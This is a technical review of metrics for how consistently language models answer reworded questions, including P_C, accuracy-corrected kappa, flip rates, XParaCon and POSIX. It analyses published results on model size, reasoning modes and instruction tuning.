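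The formula is a kappa statistic, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) offers an intuitive interpretation of a related kappa for two classifiers with equal accuracy. If we apply it to wordings, a model would score 0.4 if it copied its result from one wording to the next 40% of the time and drew a new result at its usual accuracy the other 60%.

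The correction can change a conclusion. The table shows the correction applied to the figures Faghih and colleagues report for two OpenAI models on two sets of math problems.

| Test | Model | Accuracy over all wordings | P_C | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4.1 | 90.5% | 0.97 | 0.83 |

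Adjusting for accuracy reduces GPT-4.1's large lead in consistency on GSM8K to a difference too small to be meaningful, because the published figures have only two decimals. On MATH-500, most of the lead remains, but those figures come from a sample of fewer than 150 of the benchmark's questions.

Srikanth and colleagues' own data show the same two outcomes. To find out whether models were inconsistent only on problems with a giveaway, such as a word that tends to go with one of the labels, they trained a second model on only the sentence to be reworded. They then sorted the problems by whether this model could guess the label of the original. On a dataset about social norms, the main model's accuracy was 85.8% on the guessable problems and 90.7% on the others, and its P_C was 0.909 and 0.935. The corrected scores are 0.63 and 0.61, so the apparent difference in consistency comes from accuracy.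 On a dataset of everyday scenes, P_C was higher on the guessable problems (0.914) than on the others (0.840). The corrected scores there are 0.65 and 0.51, so the model was less consistent on the problems without an obvious giveaway even after correcting for accuracy.

### Limits of the correction

At very high accuracy, the corrected score depends on a few errors. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in all ten wordings, and the other ten correctly in nine of the ten wordings. It has 99% accuracy and a P_C of 0.982, but a corrected score of only 0.09. If it were wrong on one question in every wording and right on everything else, its accuracy would still be 99%, but its corrected score would be 1. *Flip-Flop Consistency* leaves out a kappa statistic because of this sort of problem, known as the prevalence paradox. The low score correctly reflects that the model's few errors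 depend on the wording. But a user would hardly notice them, so a tester should report accuracy and P_C alongside the corrected score. For a model that is always right or always wrong, the corrected score is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The variance "due to wording" also includes noise. If a model has a 0.8 probability of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording, its corrected score over many wordings will be close to 0, even though wording has no effect. The tester therefore needs a noise floor from repeated runs here too.

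Kappa has a further problem in tests that keep only the questions a model first got right, as Yu and colleagues did with GPT-5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* shows that kappa is always 0 when exactly one of the two sides being compared has perfect accuracy. In these tests the model has perfect accuracy on the original wording, so kappa is 0 whether it fails on one reworded question or many. The failure rate is the better figure to report.

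### Two ways to count pairs

The formula for P_C picks two wordings at random and allows the same one to come up twice. With five wordings, that happens in one pair out of five, and a wording always agrees with itself. Counting only distinct pairs, as in pairwise answer agreement, removes these automatic agreements and gives a lower figure. The two are related by

P_C = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (agreement over distinct pairs).

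| Grid | P_C from the formula | P_C from distinct pairs | Corrected, from the formula | Corrected, from distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.808 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Scattered | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.25 |

The scattered grid falls below the floor in the distinct-pairs column because the floor applies to the formula that allows repeats. A negative score means the wrong answers are spread more evenly over the questions than they would be by chance.

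If the tested wordings are a sample of all the ways people might ask, distinct pairs give the better estimate, because allowing repeats overstates agreement, especially when there are few wordings. A P_C of 0.90 with repeats allowed becomes 0.886 over distinct pairs with eight wordings, but 0.85 with three. Srikanth and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues allow repeats, while Zhuo and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues count distinct pairs. A report of P_C therefore needs to state the estimator and the number of wordings.

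### Comparing rewordings with the original

P_C treats all wordings alike, but people who rely on a benchmark may want to know whether its original wording gives typical results. Faghih and colleagues measure this with the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most frequent result across all wordings. In the scattered grid, the rate is 20% if the original wording has the same accuracy as the others. In the mixed grid, it can range from 0% to 40%, depending on which questions the model gets right with the original wording, so it depends on the benchmark's wording as much as on the model.

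Flip rates split these changes by direction. One is the share of originally right questions whose most frequent result is not right, and the other is the share of originally wrong questions whose most frequent result is right. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, GPT-4.1's flip rates were 5.8% and 13.5%. Rewording still lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, because the two rates have different bases. The model lost 18 of its 309 right answers and gained 13 among the other 96 questions. Six more questions switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which brought the mismatch rate to 9.1%, or 37 questions.

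Both measures use the most frequent result, so they score a question the model answers correctly in three of five wordings the same as one it answers correctly in all five. The share of paraphrase sets with more than one answer has the opposite bias, since it counts one failure in ten wordings as heavily as five, and it cannot fall as the tester adds wordings.

### All-correct and any-correct accuracy

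All-correct accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every tested wording, and any-correct accuracy is the share it answers correctly in at least one. Both are 80% for the fixed grid. They are 60% and 100% for the mixed grid, and 0% and 100% for the scattered grid. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% with the original wordings, 58.5% all-correct and 85.7% any-correct. The small model Qwen-3 4B scored 35.7%, 16.9% and 63.0% respectively.

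Subtracting all-correct accuracy from any-correct accuracy gives the share of questions with both right and wrong results, which is a useful check on published figures. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA the difference is 27.2%, so at least 27.2% of paraphrase sets must contain more than one result, but Faghih and colleagues' main table gives 21.0% for that share. The figures probably come from different sets of wordings or different counting rules, so it is safer to compare models within one of their tables than across them.

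They read any-correct accuracy as a sign of latent knowledge, which the model has but doesn't always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when a model writes its answer freely. If a model guesses the capital of France using only the fact that it is a city, it has thousands of names to choose from. The argument is convincing for obscure names and long numbers, but much less so when there are only a few plausible answers. A model guessing at random among four options has a 25% chance of getting at least one answer right with one wording, 76% with five and 94% with ten. Grading errors add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, a question the model always gets wrong has about an 8% chance of counting as any-correct after eight wordings.

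All-correct accuracy falls for the same reason. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly would get all of five wordings right 59% of the time, and all of ten right 35%. The number of wordings can vary even within one test. Elazar and colleagues used between 2 and 20 wordings per type of fact, and in one of Faghih and colleagues' checks, a stricter filter cut the average number of paraphrases per GSM8K question from 8.4 to 4.4. A cut like that could raise all-correct accuracy simply because the model has fewer chances to fail on each question.

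The tester can fix this by choosing a number k and calculating, for each question, the chance that the model answers k randomly chosen wordings all correctly. If the model answers c of a question's n wordings correctly, that chance is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, if the model answers four of five wordings correctly, the chance that it answers two random wordings both correctly is 6/10.

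### XParaCon

XParaCon, short for cross-paraphrase consistency, is Choi's measure for multiple-choice questions. Each question has three wordings, and the eight orders of the options give an accuracy for each wording. Choi takes their standard deviation, averages it over all questions, and reports

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

The minus sign makes a higher score better, and the logarithm means that each extra point corresponds to half the deviation, so the gap between two scores doesn't directly show the size of the difference in deviation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 2.186 on general knowledge, and the 70B version scored about 50% higher, at 3.219. Converting these scores back (2 to the power of minus the score) gives average deviations of about 0.220 and 0.107, so the larger model's accuracy varied about half as much between wordings. A change from 5 to 6 would also halve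 the deviation, but only from 0.031 to 0.016, which few users would notice. A perfectly consistent model has no finite score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Choi doesn't specify which standard deviation his formula uses. The two standard versions, which divide by the number of wordings or by one less, give scores that differ by 0.29 when there are three wordings. The choice doesn't affect comparisons among his models, but it could mislead anyone comparing his scores with their own. XParaCon also doesn't correct for accuracy, so models that are nearly always right have an advantage here too.

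### POSIX

All the measures so far register a change only when the model's answer or its correctness changes. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, a name that stands for prompt sensitivity index, instead measure how much the probability of a response changes. The model first responds to each of N wordings. For each response y_j, which the model gave to wording x_j, they then calculate how probable the same response would have been under another wording x_i:

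|log [P(y_j given x_i) / P(y_j given x_j)]| / (number of tokens in y_j).

They average this over all N(N − 1) pairs of a response and a different wording, then over all paraphrase sets. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long responses from dominating the average.

Suppose a model gives the single-token answer "Cardiff" to two wordings of a question, with a probability of 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other. Pairwise agreement and P_C are both perfect because the answer is the same. The POSIX score is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, because the rewording halved the probability. This drop can be an early warning, since a further fall might change the answer.

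Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index to rise when responses are more varied, more evenly divided, or further apart in meaning, and when the model's confidence in the same response shifts. It combines all four in one number, so a high score doesn't show which is responsible. They acknowledge that two responses with the same meaning but different words can also raise it. The index doesn't use the correct answer and has no upper limit. Calculating it requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full.

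Srikanth and colleagues decided against basing their measure on confidence. Low confidence in the right answer may mean that the model misunderstood the wording, or that it understood the problem and couldn't solve it. POSIX partly avoids this objection by comparing probabilities between wordings of the same question, since the problem's difficulty should stay the same.

### Choosing a measure

| What the tester wants to know | Measure |
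|---|---|
| Do people who ask differently get the same answer, right or wrong? | Pairwise answer agreement |
| Would a rewording change whether the answer is right? | P_C, with the accuracy and the estimator |
| Which of two models with different accuracy is more consistent? | Accuracy-corrected consistency |
| Is the benchmark's own wording typical? | Mismatch rate |
| Does rewording lose right answers or gain them? | Flip rates, with the number of questions behind each |
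| How many questions show any instability? | Share of paraphrase sets with more than one answer, at a fixed number of wordings |
| How often can a user rely on every wording? | All-correct accuracy, at a fixed number of wordings |
| Can the model produce the right answer at all? | Any-correct accuracy, on questions that are hard to guess |
| How far does accuracy on a multiple-choice question vary between wordings? | Average standard deviation, with or without XParaCon's logarithm |
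| Does wording shift the model's probabilities even when the answer stays the same? | POSIX |

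## How consistency changes with model size

Developers often release a model in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, and the larger versions are usually more accurate. It is harder to tell whether they are also less sensitive to wording, because making fewer errors in itself limits how often a model can answer one paraphrase correctly and another incorrectly.

### Accuracy and consistency across 34 models

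In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models, from 560 million parameters to more than 70 billion. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the models chose one of four options for the original and each paraphrase. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. It gave three different answers to 1.6% to 4.8% of questions, and all four to fewer than 1%.

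They then plotted each model's accuracy on each benchmark against the share of questions it answered the same way throughout. For models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51, so the more accurate models tended to be less consistent. For larger models, it was +0.79. The combined plot is U-shaped, with the most consistent models being those with the lowest and highest accuracy.

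Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the most often wrong. Their accuracy table suggests a simpler explanation. The six weakest models come from five different developers, yet their scores match to within a percentage point on every benchmark. For example, they all score about 22% on one set of science questions, 27% on another, and 25% on common sense. That would be an unlikely coincidence unless the models all chose the same option number nearly every time. Each model's accuracy would then be the share of questions with the right answer in that position, and its consistency would be almost perfect.

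These six models include BLOOM with 560 million parameters and Falcon with 7 billion, so they don't seem to have size in common. They may have been unable to follow the instruction to reply with an option number. They account for about a quarter of the points in the smaller group, all at the far left of the graph, which is enough to pull the fitted line down there.

All the models in the larger group average at least 72% accuracy, so dividing the models by size also largely divides them by accuracy. Part of the positive correlation comes from high accuracy itself, and part comes from differences between benchmarks. Most of the larger models were least accurate on RACE, a reading comprehension test, and answers also varied most on RACE. The two correlations therefore provide little evidence about the effect of size itself. The correction for accuracy would help, but it can't be applied because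 the paper shows consistency only in graphs.

Rewording the questions hardly changed how the models ranked. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. But Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that at least 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The rankings were stable partly because the models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, but two models a point apart could easily swap places.

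### One series in six sizes

Comparing models from a single series removes many of the differences between developers. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, an open series from Alibaba, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) to 32 billion. The table shows the share of paraphrase sets that produced more than one result.

| Size | GSM8K (school math) | MATH-500 (competition math) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
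|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.6% | 27.1% | 41.1% | 8.2% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 21.5% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| 4B | 23.1% | 14.6% | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| 8B | 20.8% | 9.1% | 31.4% | 35.6% |
| 14B | 17.2% | 6.3% | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| 32B | 16.5% | 12.3% | 25.8% | 35.5% |

On GSM8K, the share of questions answered inconsistently falls with each increase in model size. On SimpleQA, that share is more than four times as high for the largest model as for the smallest. The smallest model gets almost nothing right on SimpleQA and declines to answer 90% of the original questions, so most of its apparent consistency comes from repeated non-answers. The 1.7B model attempts more than a third of the questions, and the inconsistent share rises to 47.2%.

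Most of these mixed sets on SimpleQA contain wrong answers and non-answers but no right answer. The gap between any-correct and all-correct accuracy excludes sets with no right answer. It rises from 0.3% for the 0.6B model to 2.1% at 1.7B and 7.1% at 32B. For GPT-4.1, which answers 38% of the original questions correctly, the gap is 24.2%.

Both trends can hold because a model is most inconsistent on questions it can only sometimes answer. As models improve, they typically go from answering a question correctly in no wordings, to some, to all. The smallest Qwen model already gets 58% of GSM8K wordings right, so further improvement mostly moves questions from some wordings to all, and inconsistency falls. On SimpleQA, even the 32B model is right only 4% of the time, so improvement mostly moves questions from no wordings to some, which raises inconsistency along with accuracy.

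### Are larger models more consistent than their accuracy predicts?

For the two math benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues report the average accuracy over all wordings and the chance that a model gets one of two wordings of a question right and the other wrong. These two figures are enough to calculate accuracy-corrected consistency.

| Size | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K P_C | GSM8K corrected | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 P_C | MATH-500 corrected |
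|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 58.3% | 0.77 | 0.53 | 55.4% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 1.7B | 77.4% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 73.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 85.6% | 0.88 | 0.51 | 87.0% | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 8B | 87.0% | 0.89 | 0.51 | 82.3% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 14B | 89.0% | 0.91 | 0.54 | 89.3% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 32B | 88.9% | 0.91 | 0.54 | 87.7% | 0.95 | 0.77 |

On GSM8K, P_C rises with model size from 0.77 to 0.91, but the corrected score stays between 0.51 and 0.54, a difference within the rounding error of the published figures. The larger models are therefore more consistent on this benchmark only to the extent that they are more accurate. On MATH-500, the three larger models all score higher than the three smaller ones. This may be a real effect of size, but each score is based on fewer than 150 questions.

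Faulty rewordings may be hiding an advantage of the larger models on GSM8K. At every size, average accuracy over all wordings is 4 to 6 points below accuracy on the original wording. We would expect a similar drop at every size if some rewordings had changed the correct answer, although training on the original questions could also cause it. When GPT-5 also had to approve the rewordings, the 32B model's mismatch rate fell from 4.1% to 2.9%, while the 0.6B model's rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. The corrected scores for the larger models are therefore probably too low.

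The accuracy correction doesn't work for the two factual benchmarks, because the published disagreement figures also count switches between a wrong answer and no answer. A similar correction is possible with three grades (correct, wrong and no answer). If the grades were spread at random over the questions, two wordings of a question would get different grades at a rate of 1 − Σp², where p is the model's overall share of each grade. Dividing the observed disagreement by this rate and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score on the same scale.

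On TruthfulQA, this score is about 0.64 for the 0.6B model and 0.76 for each of the three largest models. On SimpleQA, it rises from 0.49 at 1.7B to 0.66 at 32B. So on factual questions, the larger models seem more consistent than expected from their mix of grades. But on SimpleQA, they are mostly consistent in whether they attempt a question, because all the Qwen models are nearly always wrong when they attempt one.

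### Step-by-step reasoning

Many recent models can write out their working before they answer, which can reduce a small model's errors as much as a large increase in size would. Qwen 3 models do this in their thinking mode, and Faghih and colleagues ran all six sizes with that mode on and off.

On GSM8K, thinking raised the 0.6B model's accuracy from 58.3% to 78.4% and its P_C from 0.77 to 0.84, about equal to the 1.7B model without thinking. The 4B model with thinking (90.9% accuracy and a P_C of 0.92) slightly outperformed the 32B model without it (88.9% and 0.91). Some of the difference between a large model with thinking and a small one without it could therefore come from thinking rather than size. The corrected scores with thinking on are between 0.51 and 0.57, so on this benchmark thinking, like size, seems to improve consistency mainly by improving accuracy.

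Thinking also lowered the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA at all six model sizes, but it raised the rate on SimpleQA at four of the six. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and it can make the model more likely to guess. With thinking on, the 0.6B model attempted 62% of the original SimpleQA questions, up from 10%, and got almost all of them wrong. Its mismatch rate rose from 9.1% to 28.4%.

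Lunardi and colleagues got a less favourable result from chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to reason step by step. Consistency dropped by about 7%, and for most models accuracy improved by less than 3%. Their set-up differed from that of Faghih and colleagues in several ways that could explain this:

- **Training:** Faghih and colleagues used a mode that Qwen 3's developers had built into the models. Lunardi and colleagues prompted a mixture of mostly older models to reason, and many of them couldn't do it reliably.
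- **Randomness:** Lunardi and colleagues had each model write five lines of reasoning for each wording and took the most common answer. Getting five different lines requires some randomness, while their ordinary test always took the most probable answer. Some of the drop may therefore be noise.
- **Task:** Faghih and colleagues found the clearest gains in math, where working through the steps helps most. Lunardi and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions, many of which depend on knowledge or reading.
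- **Starting point:** Some of the 34 models apparently chose the same option every time. If reasoning makes such a model respond to the question, its consistency falls because it has improved. One of these models, EuroLLM-1.7B, was among the three whose accuracy rose by more than the usual amount.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested a smaller and a larger commercial model, each with and without reasoning. They wrote 350 logic questions with four reformulations each and required a correct answer to each of the five versions. Most of the reformulations change the logical form. For example, "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The two are equivalent, but recognising this takes a step of inference. One kind reverses the correct answer. Only the version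 they call passive voice is a plain rewording.

| Model | Original version | Original and plain rewording | All five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 98.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 98.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 99.0% | 86.6% |

The second column covers only the 300 questions that had a plain rewording, so it can be higher than the first. Without reasoning, the two models do equally well on the original questions and on plain rewordings. The larger one does better only when the reformulation makes the logic harder to follow, and turning on reasoning removes nearly all of that advantage. Telling GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step, without turning on its reasoning setting, raised its score by only 1.4 points, which suggests that built-in and prompted reasoning can have quite different effects.

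Reasoning left GPT-5.4's overall score unchanged at 86.6% because gains and losses across question types cancelled out. It raised the score on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered it on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, because the model began to reply that the answer could not be determined. Excluding the "all" and "some" questions, reasoning raised the overall score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

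### Worst-case failures

A larger model can be more consistent on average and still fail on some wordings. Yu and colleagues looked for such wordings with the paraphrase writer they had trained to cause errors. For each question a model had answered correctly, they generated five paraphrases and counted a failure if the model gave a wrong answer to at least one that passed a meaning check. SimpleQuestions and PopQA in the table below are collections of factual questions.

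| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.7% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.2% | 81.9% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.4% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 17.6% | 14.6% |

Within the Qwen2.5 series, a tenfold increase in size made no real difference on PopQA or TruthfulQA. The model that wrote the paraphrases was trained by attacking the 3B model, so wordings that defeat a small model evidently also work on a larger one in the same series.

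However, the result depends on how strong the attack is. Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller paraphrase writer with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models held up better against it. On TruthfulQA, the failure rate fell from 83.3% for the 3B model to 68.2% for the 32B model. An attack that breaks over 80% of answers at every size may be too strong to show a difference between model sizes.

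The test is also harder for stronger models, because each model is tested only on the questions it first answered correctly. On TruthfulQA, that was 246 questions for Qwen2.5-3B, 374 for the 32B version and 645 for GPT-5. The larger models probably answer their extra questions less reliably, so similar failure rates could hide some improvement on the questions that all the models first answered correctly.

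GPT-5's rates are much lower, so a strong model can resist most of these rewordings. But OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, so we can't attribute the improvement to parameter count. Some of GPT-5's remaining failures may be errors in the test. The automatic check accepted 87.5% of single paraphrases on TruthfulQA, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. If about 5% of the accepted paraphrases changed the meaning, more than a fifth of questions with five accepted paraphrases would have at least one that did.

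### Newer commercial models

Most of the detailed evidence concerns open models or older commercial ones. The newest models tested are those that Rabanser and colleagues ran as agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May 2026. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and occasional typos, so the test measures robustness to more than paraphrasing.

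They report that prompt robustness, measured by overall accuracy, generally improves with model size and is modestly better in the latest models, but still varies widely between models. It also depends on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on simulated customer service, where only a few sequences of actions make sense. Several lost much more on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks, probably because a slightly different reading of a request can lead to a completely different web search.

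In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, answers to the bird flu questions varied no more between reformulations of the prompt than chance would explain. On 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's answers to different reformulations were more alike than its answers to the same prompt repeated 30 times. But the reformulations changed how the model was told to reason, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of rewording the question.

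The evidence that larger models are more consistent is weaker in tests that vary the prompt template. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) examined models that answer questions about images. Changing the format shifted accuracy by 7.1 points for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL and 2.6 points for the 32B version, but in the Gemma 3 series the 27B model varied more than a smaller one (5.9 points against 3.9). Models in the GPT-5.2 family also varied substantially. In a 2024 study of Llama-2-chat by Cao and colleagues, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), going from 7B to 70B raised average performance but also slightly raised the standard deviation across prompts, from 0.133 to 0.156. The 70B model still scored only 9.4% with its worst prompt.

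## What instruction tuning and preference training do to consistency

Instruction tuning and preference training could make a model's answers more or less consistent. Seeing the same kind of request in many phrasings might teach a model to ignore the phrasing, but training it to follow prompts closely might make it react to details that don't matter. Researchers who compared base models with their instruct versions have reported both outcomes.

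### Base and instruct models compared with POSIX

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the base and instruct versions of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the multiple-choice questions in MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample responses. For each prompt, they made 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates, and 20 paraphrased by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They calculated POSIX, which measures how much the probability of a response changes when the prompt changes, so a lower score means less sensitivity.

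The Llama-2 and Mistral base models were also fine-tuned on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, with no preference training afterwards, to test the effect of instruction tuning alone.

| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 7B, FLAN only | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
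| Llama-2 7B, chat | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B, FLAN only | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3 8B, base | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3 8B, instruct | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 7B, base | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 7B, instruct | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

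They conclude that instruct models are generally less sensitive than their base models to the template on MMLU, with Mistral as the exception, and tend to be more sensitive to everything else. The Alpaca template scores don't fit that summary, because no instruct model is more sensitive than its base model on them. The clearest result is that all four instruct models are more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests. For paraphrased MMLU questions, the differences are small except for OLMo.

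The chat and instruct versions were mostly less sensitive than the versions trained only on FLAN. Chatterjee and colleagues name one exception, MMLU templates, and suggest that FLAN helps there because it contains many multiple-choice tasks in many templates. Their figures also show an exception for paraphrases on Alpaca. Training Llama-2 on FLAN hardly changed its sensitivity score (0.25 to 0.27), while the chat version scored 0.66. Preference training could explain this difference, but so could the instruction data, because Meta did not make the chat version from the FLAN one and used different instruction data.

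### Tracking the effects of word combinations

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, came to the opposite conclusion after testing 50 open models. Their main tests used multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU in five templates. The templates differed only in small details, such as "Answer:" or "ANSWER::" before the reply and "A." or "A)" before an option. Their measure looks at how the words of a question combine to produce the model's output:

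1. They give the model a question and record a score for the correct option, the logarithm of its odds: log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the option's probability.
2. They hide words in the question and options, in every possible combination, and record the score each time. With n words there are 2ⁿ versions.
3. They calculate the effect of each combination of words, which is what it adds to the score beyond the effects of its parts. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. Their joint effect is the score with both words visible, minus the score with only "green", minus the score with only "hand", plus the score with neither. If those scores were 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the effect would be 1.2. The effects of all the combinations, added to the score with every word hidden, give back the original score exactly.
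4. They repeat this with another template and compare the effects, ignoring those that are below about a tenth of the largest under both templates. For each remaining combination they divide the change in its effect by the average size of the two effects. The result is 0 if nothing changed and 2 if the effect switched between positive and negative. The model's score is the average of these results.

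One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the template changed, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

The instruct model was less sensitive than the base model in 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception was OLMoE, whose score rose slightly from 1.711 to 1.723. Some of the improvements were small. Llama-2 7B's score fell from 1.716 to 1.691, while Qwen2 7B's fell from 1.578 to 1.368. Most of the improvement was in the effects of small groups of words, and the effects of large groups remained unstable.

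Qin and colleagues examined cases in which two templates led to the same answer, and found that 60% to 80% of the important effects still switched sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. They interpret this as hidden instability. However, changes in different effects can cancel out, and the measure counts a sign switch in a small effect as heavily as one in a large effect. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the answer is about to change, although models with lower scores tended to give the same answer across templates more often.

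A simpler internal measure, the similarity of a model's final internal states under different templates, does not show the same advantage for instruct models. The states were more alike in the instruct model for only 7 of the 15 pairs. The paper considers this measure too coarse, since a large change in the internal state may have little influence on the output. It also attributes the main result to supervised fine-tuning, but many instruct models, including the Llama-2 chat models, also had preference training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

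### Instruction tuning by itself

In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared the original LLaMA 7B with ten versions fine-tuned on different instruction datasets. They reused the reworded facts that Elazar and colleagues had collected for BERT and checked whether the model's most probable answer stayed the same across wordings. The base model's consistency was 81.9%, and the tuned models ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%. Six beat the base model by more than the variation between prompts (1.4 points), and none fell below it by more than that. Accuracy stayed between 69.6% and 73.6%, close to the base model's 71.8%, so better factual knowledge can't explain much of the gain.

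The tuned models' scores also varied less when the instructions before MMLU questions changed. The gap between the best and worst of three instructions was 1.6 points for the base model and between 0.2 and 1.1 points for the tuned ones. This agrees with an earlier result in *Mind the instructions* (2023), where predictions across 15 templates were more consistent in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

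To explain the gain on facts, Fierro and colleagues looked at the model's internal representation of each sentence's subject. In all ten tuned models, it contained more words associated with that subject than in the base model, even in the tuned models that had not become more consistent. But those models were less likely to pick out the right word in their later layers. More readily available knowledge therefore seems to help only if the model can still retrieve the right piece.

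### A model that gives one answer to everything

Learning a task can also make a model less consistent. Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on between 1% and 100% of the training examples for three of their reasoning datasets, where every problem has two possible answers. With 5% of the examples or fewer, the model gave the same answer to every problem. It was right about half the time, and its P_C was very high. With more examples, its accuracy rose and its P_C fell.

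A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect consistency score of 1, even after the score is corrected for accuracy, because it gets each set of paraphrases entirely right or entirely wrong. A tester can detect this by counting how often the model gives each answer.

More pretraining, by contrast, raised both accuracy and P_C. Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens. Up to 100 million tokens, P_C rose faster than accuracy alone would explain. After that, the share of the variance due to wording stayed about the same, so further gains in P_C came mainly from accuracy.

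The RoBERTa experiments used a model trained for a single task, so they don't directly test instruction tuning. But the same effect could distort a comparison between a base model and an instruct model if the base model picks option A regardless of the question.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict disappears when we compare results for the same kind of change. Chatterjee and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both found the instruct versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and OLMo 7B less sensitive than the base versions to template changes on multiple-choice questions. They disagree only about Mistral. The increases in sensitivity that Chatterjee and colleagues found were mostly for spelling errors and reworded questions.

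That can't be the whole explanation, because Qin and colleagues also paraphrased open-ended requests, mainly with Llama-2 models, and still found the instruct models less sensitive. But the POSIX score of Llama-2 7B more than doubled for the same kind of change. Qin and colleagues' measure is less suited to this test because it tracks the effects of particular words, some of which a paraphrase replaces. Still, the contrast suggests that the choice of measure matters too.

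Sharper probabilities are a likely reason for the high POSIX scores. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and training raises the odds of each to the fifth power. In every wording the more probable answer remains the same, so pairwise agreement and P_C don't change at temperature zero. POSIX can change in either direction:

| Effect of the rewording | Probability of the original answer before sharpening | Log ratio before | Log ratio after |
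|---|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 0.9, then 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| The answer changes | 0.6, then 0.4 | 0.41 | 2.03 |

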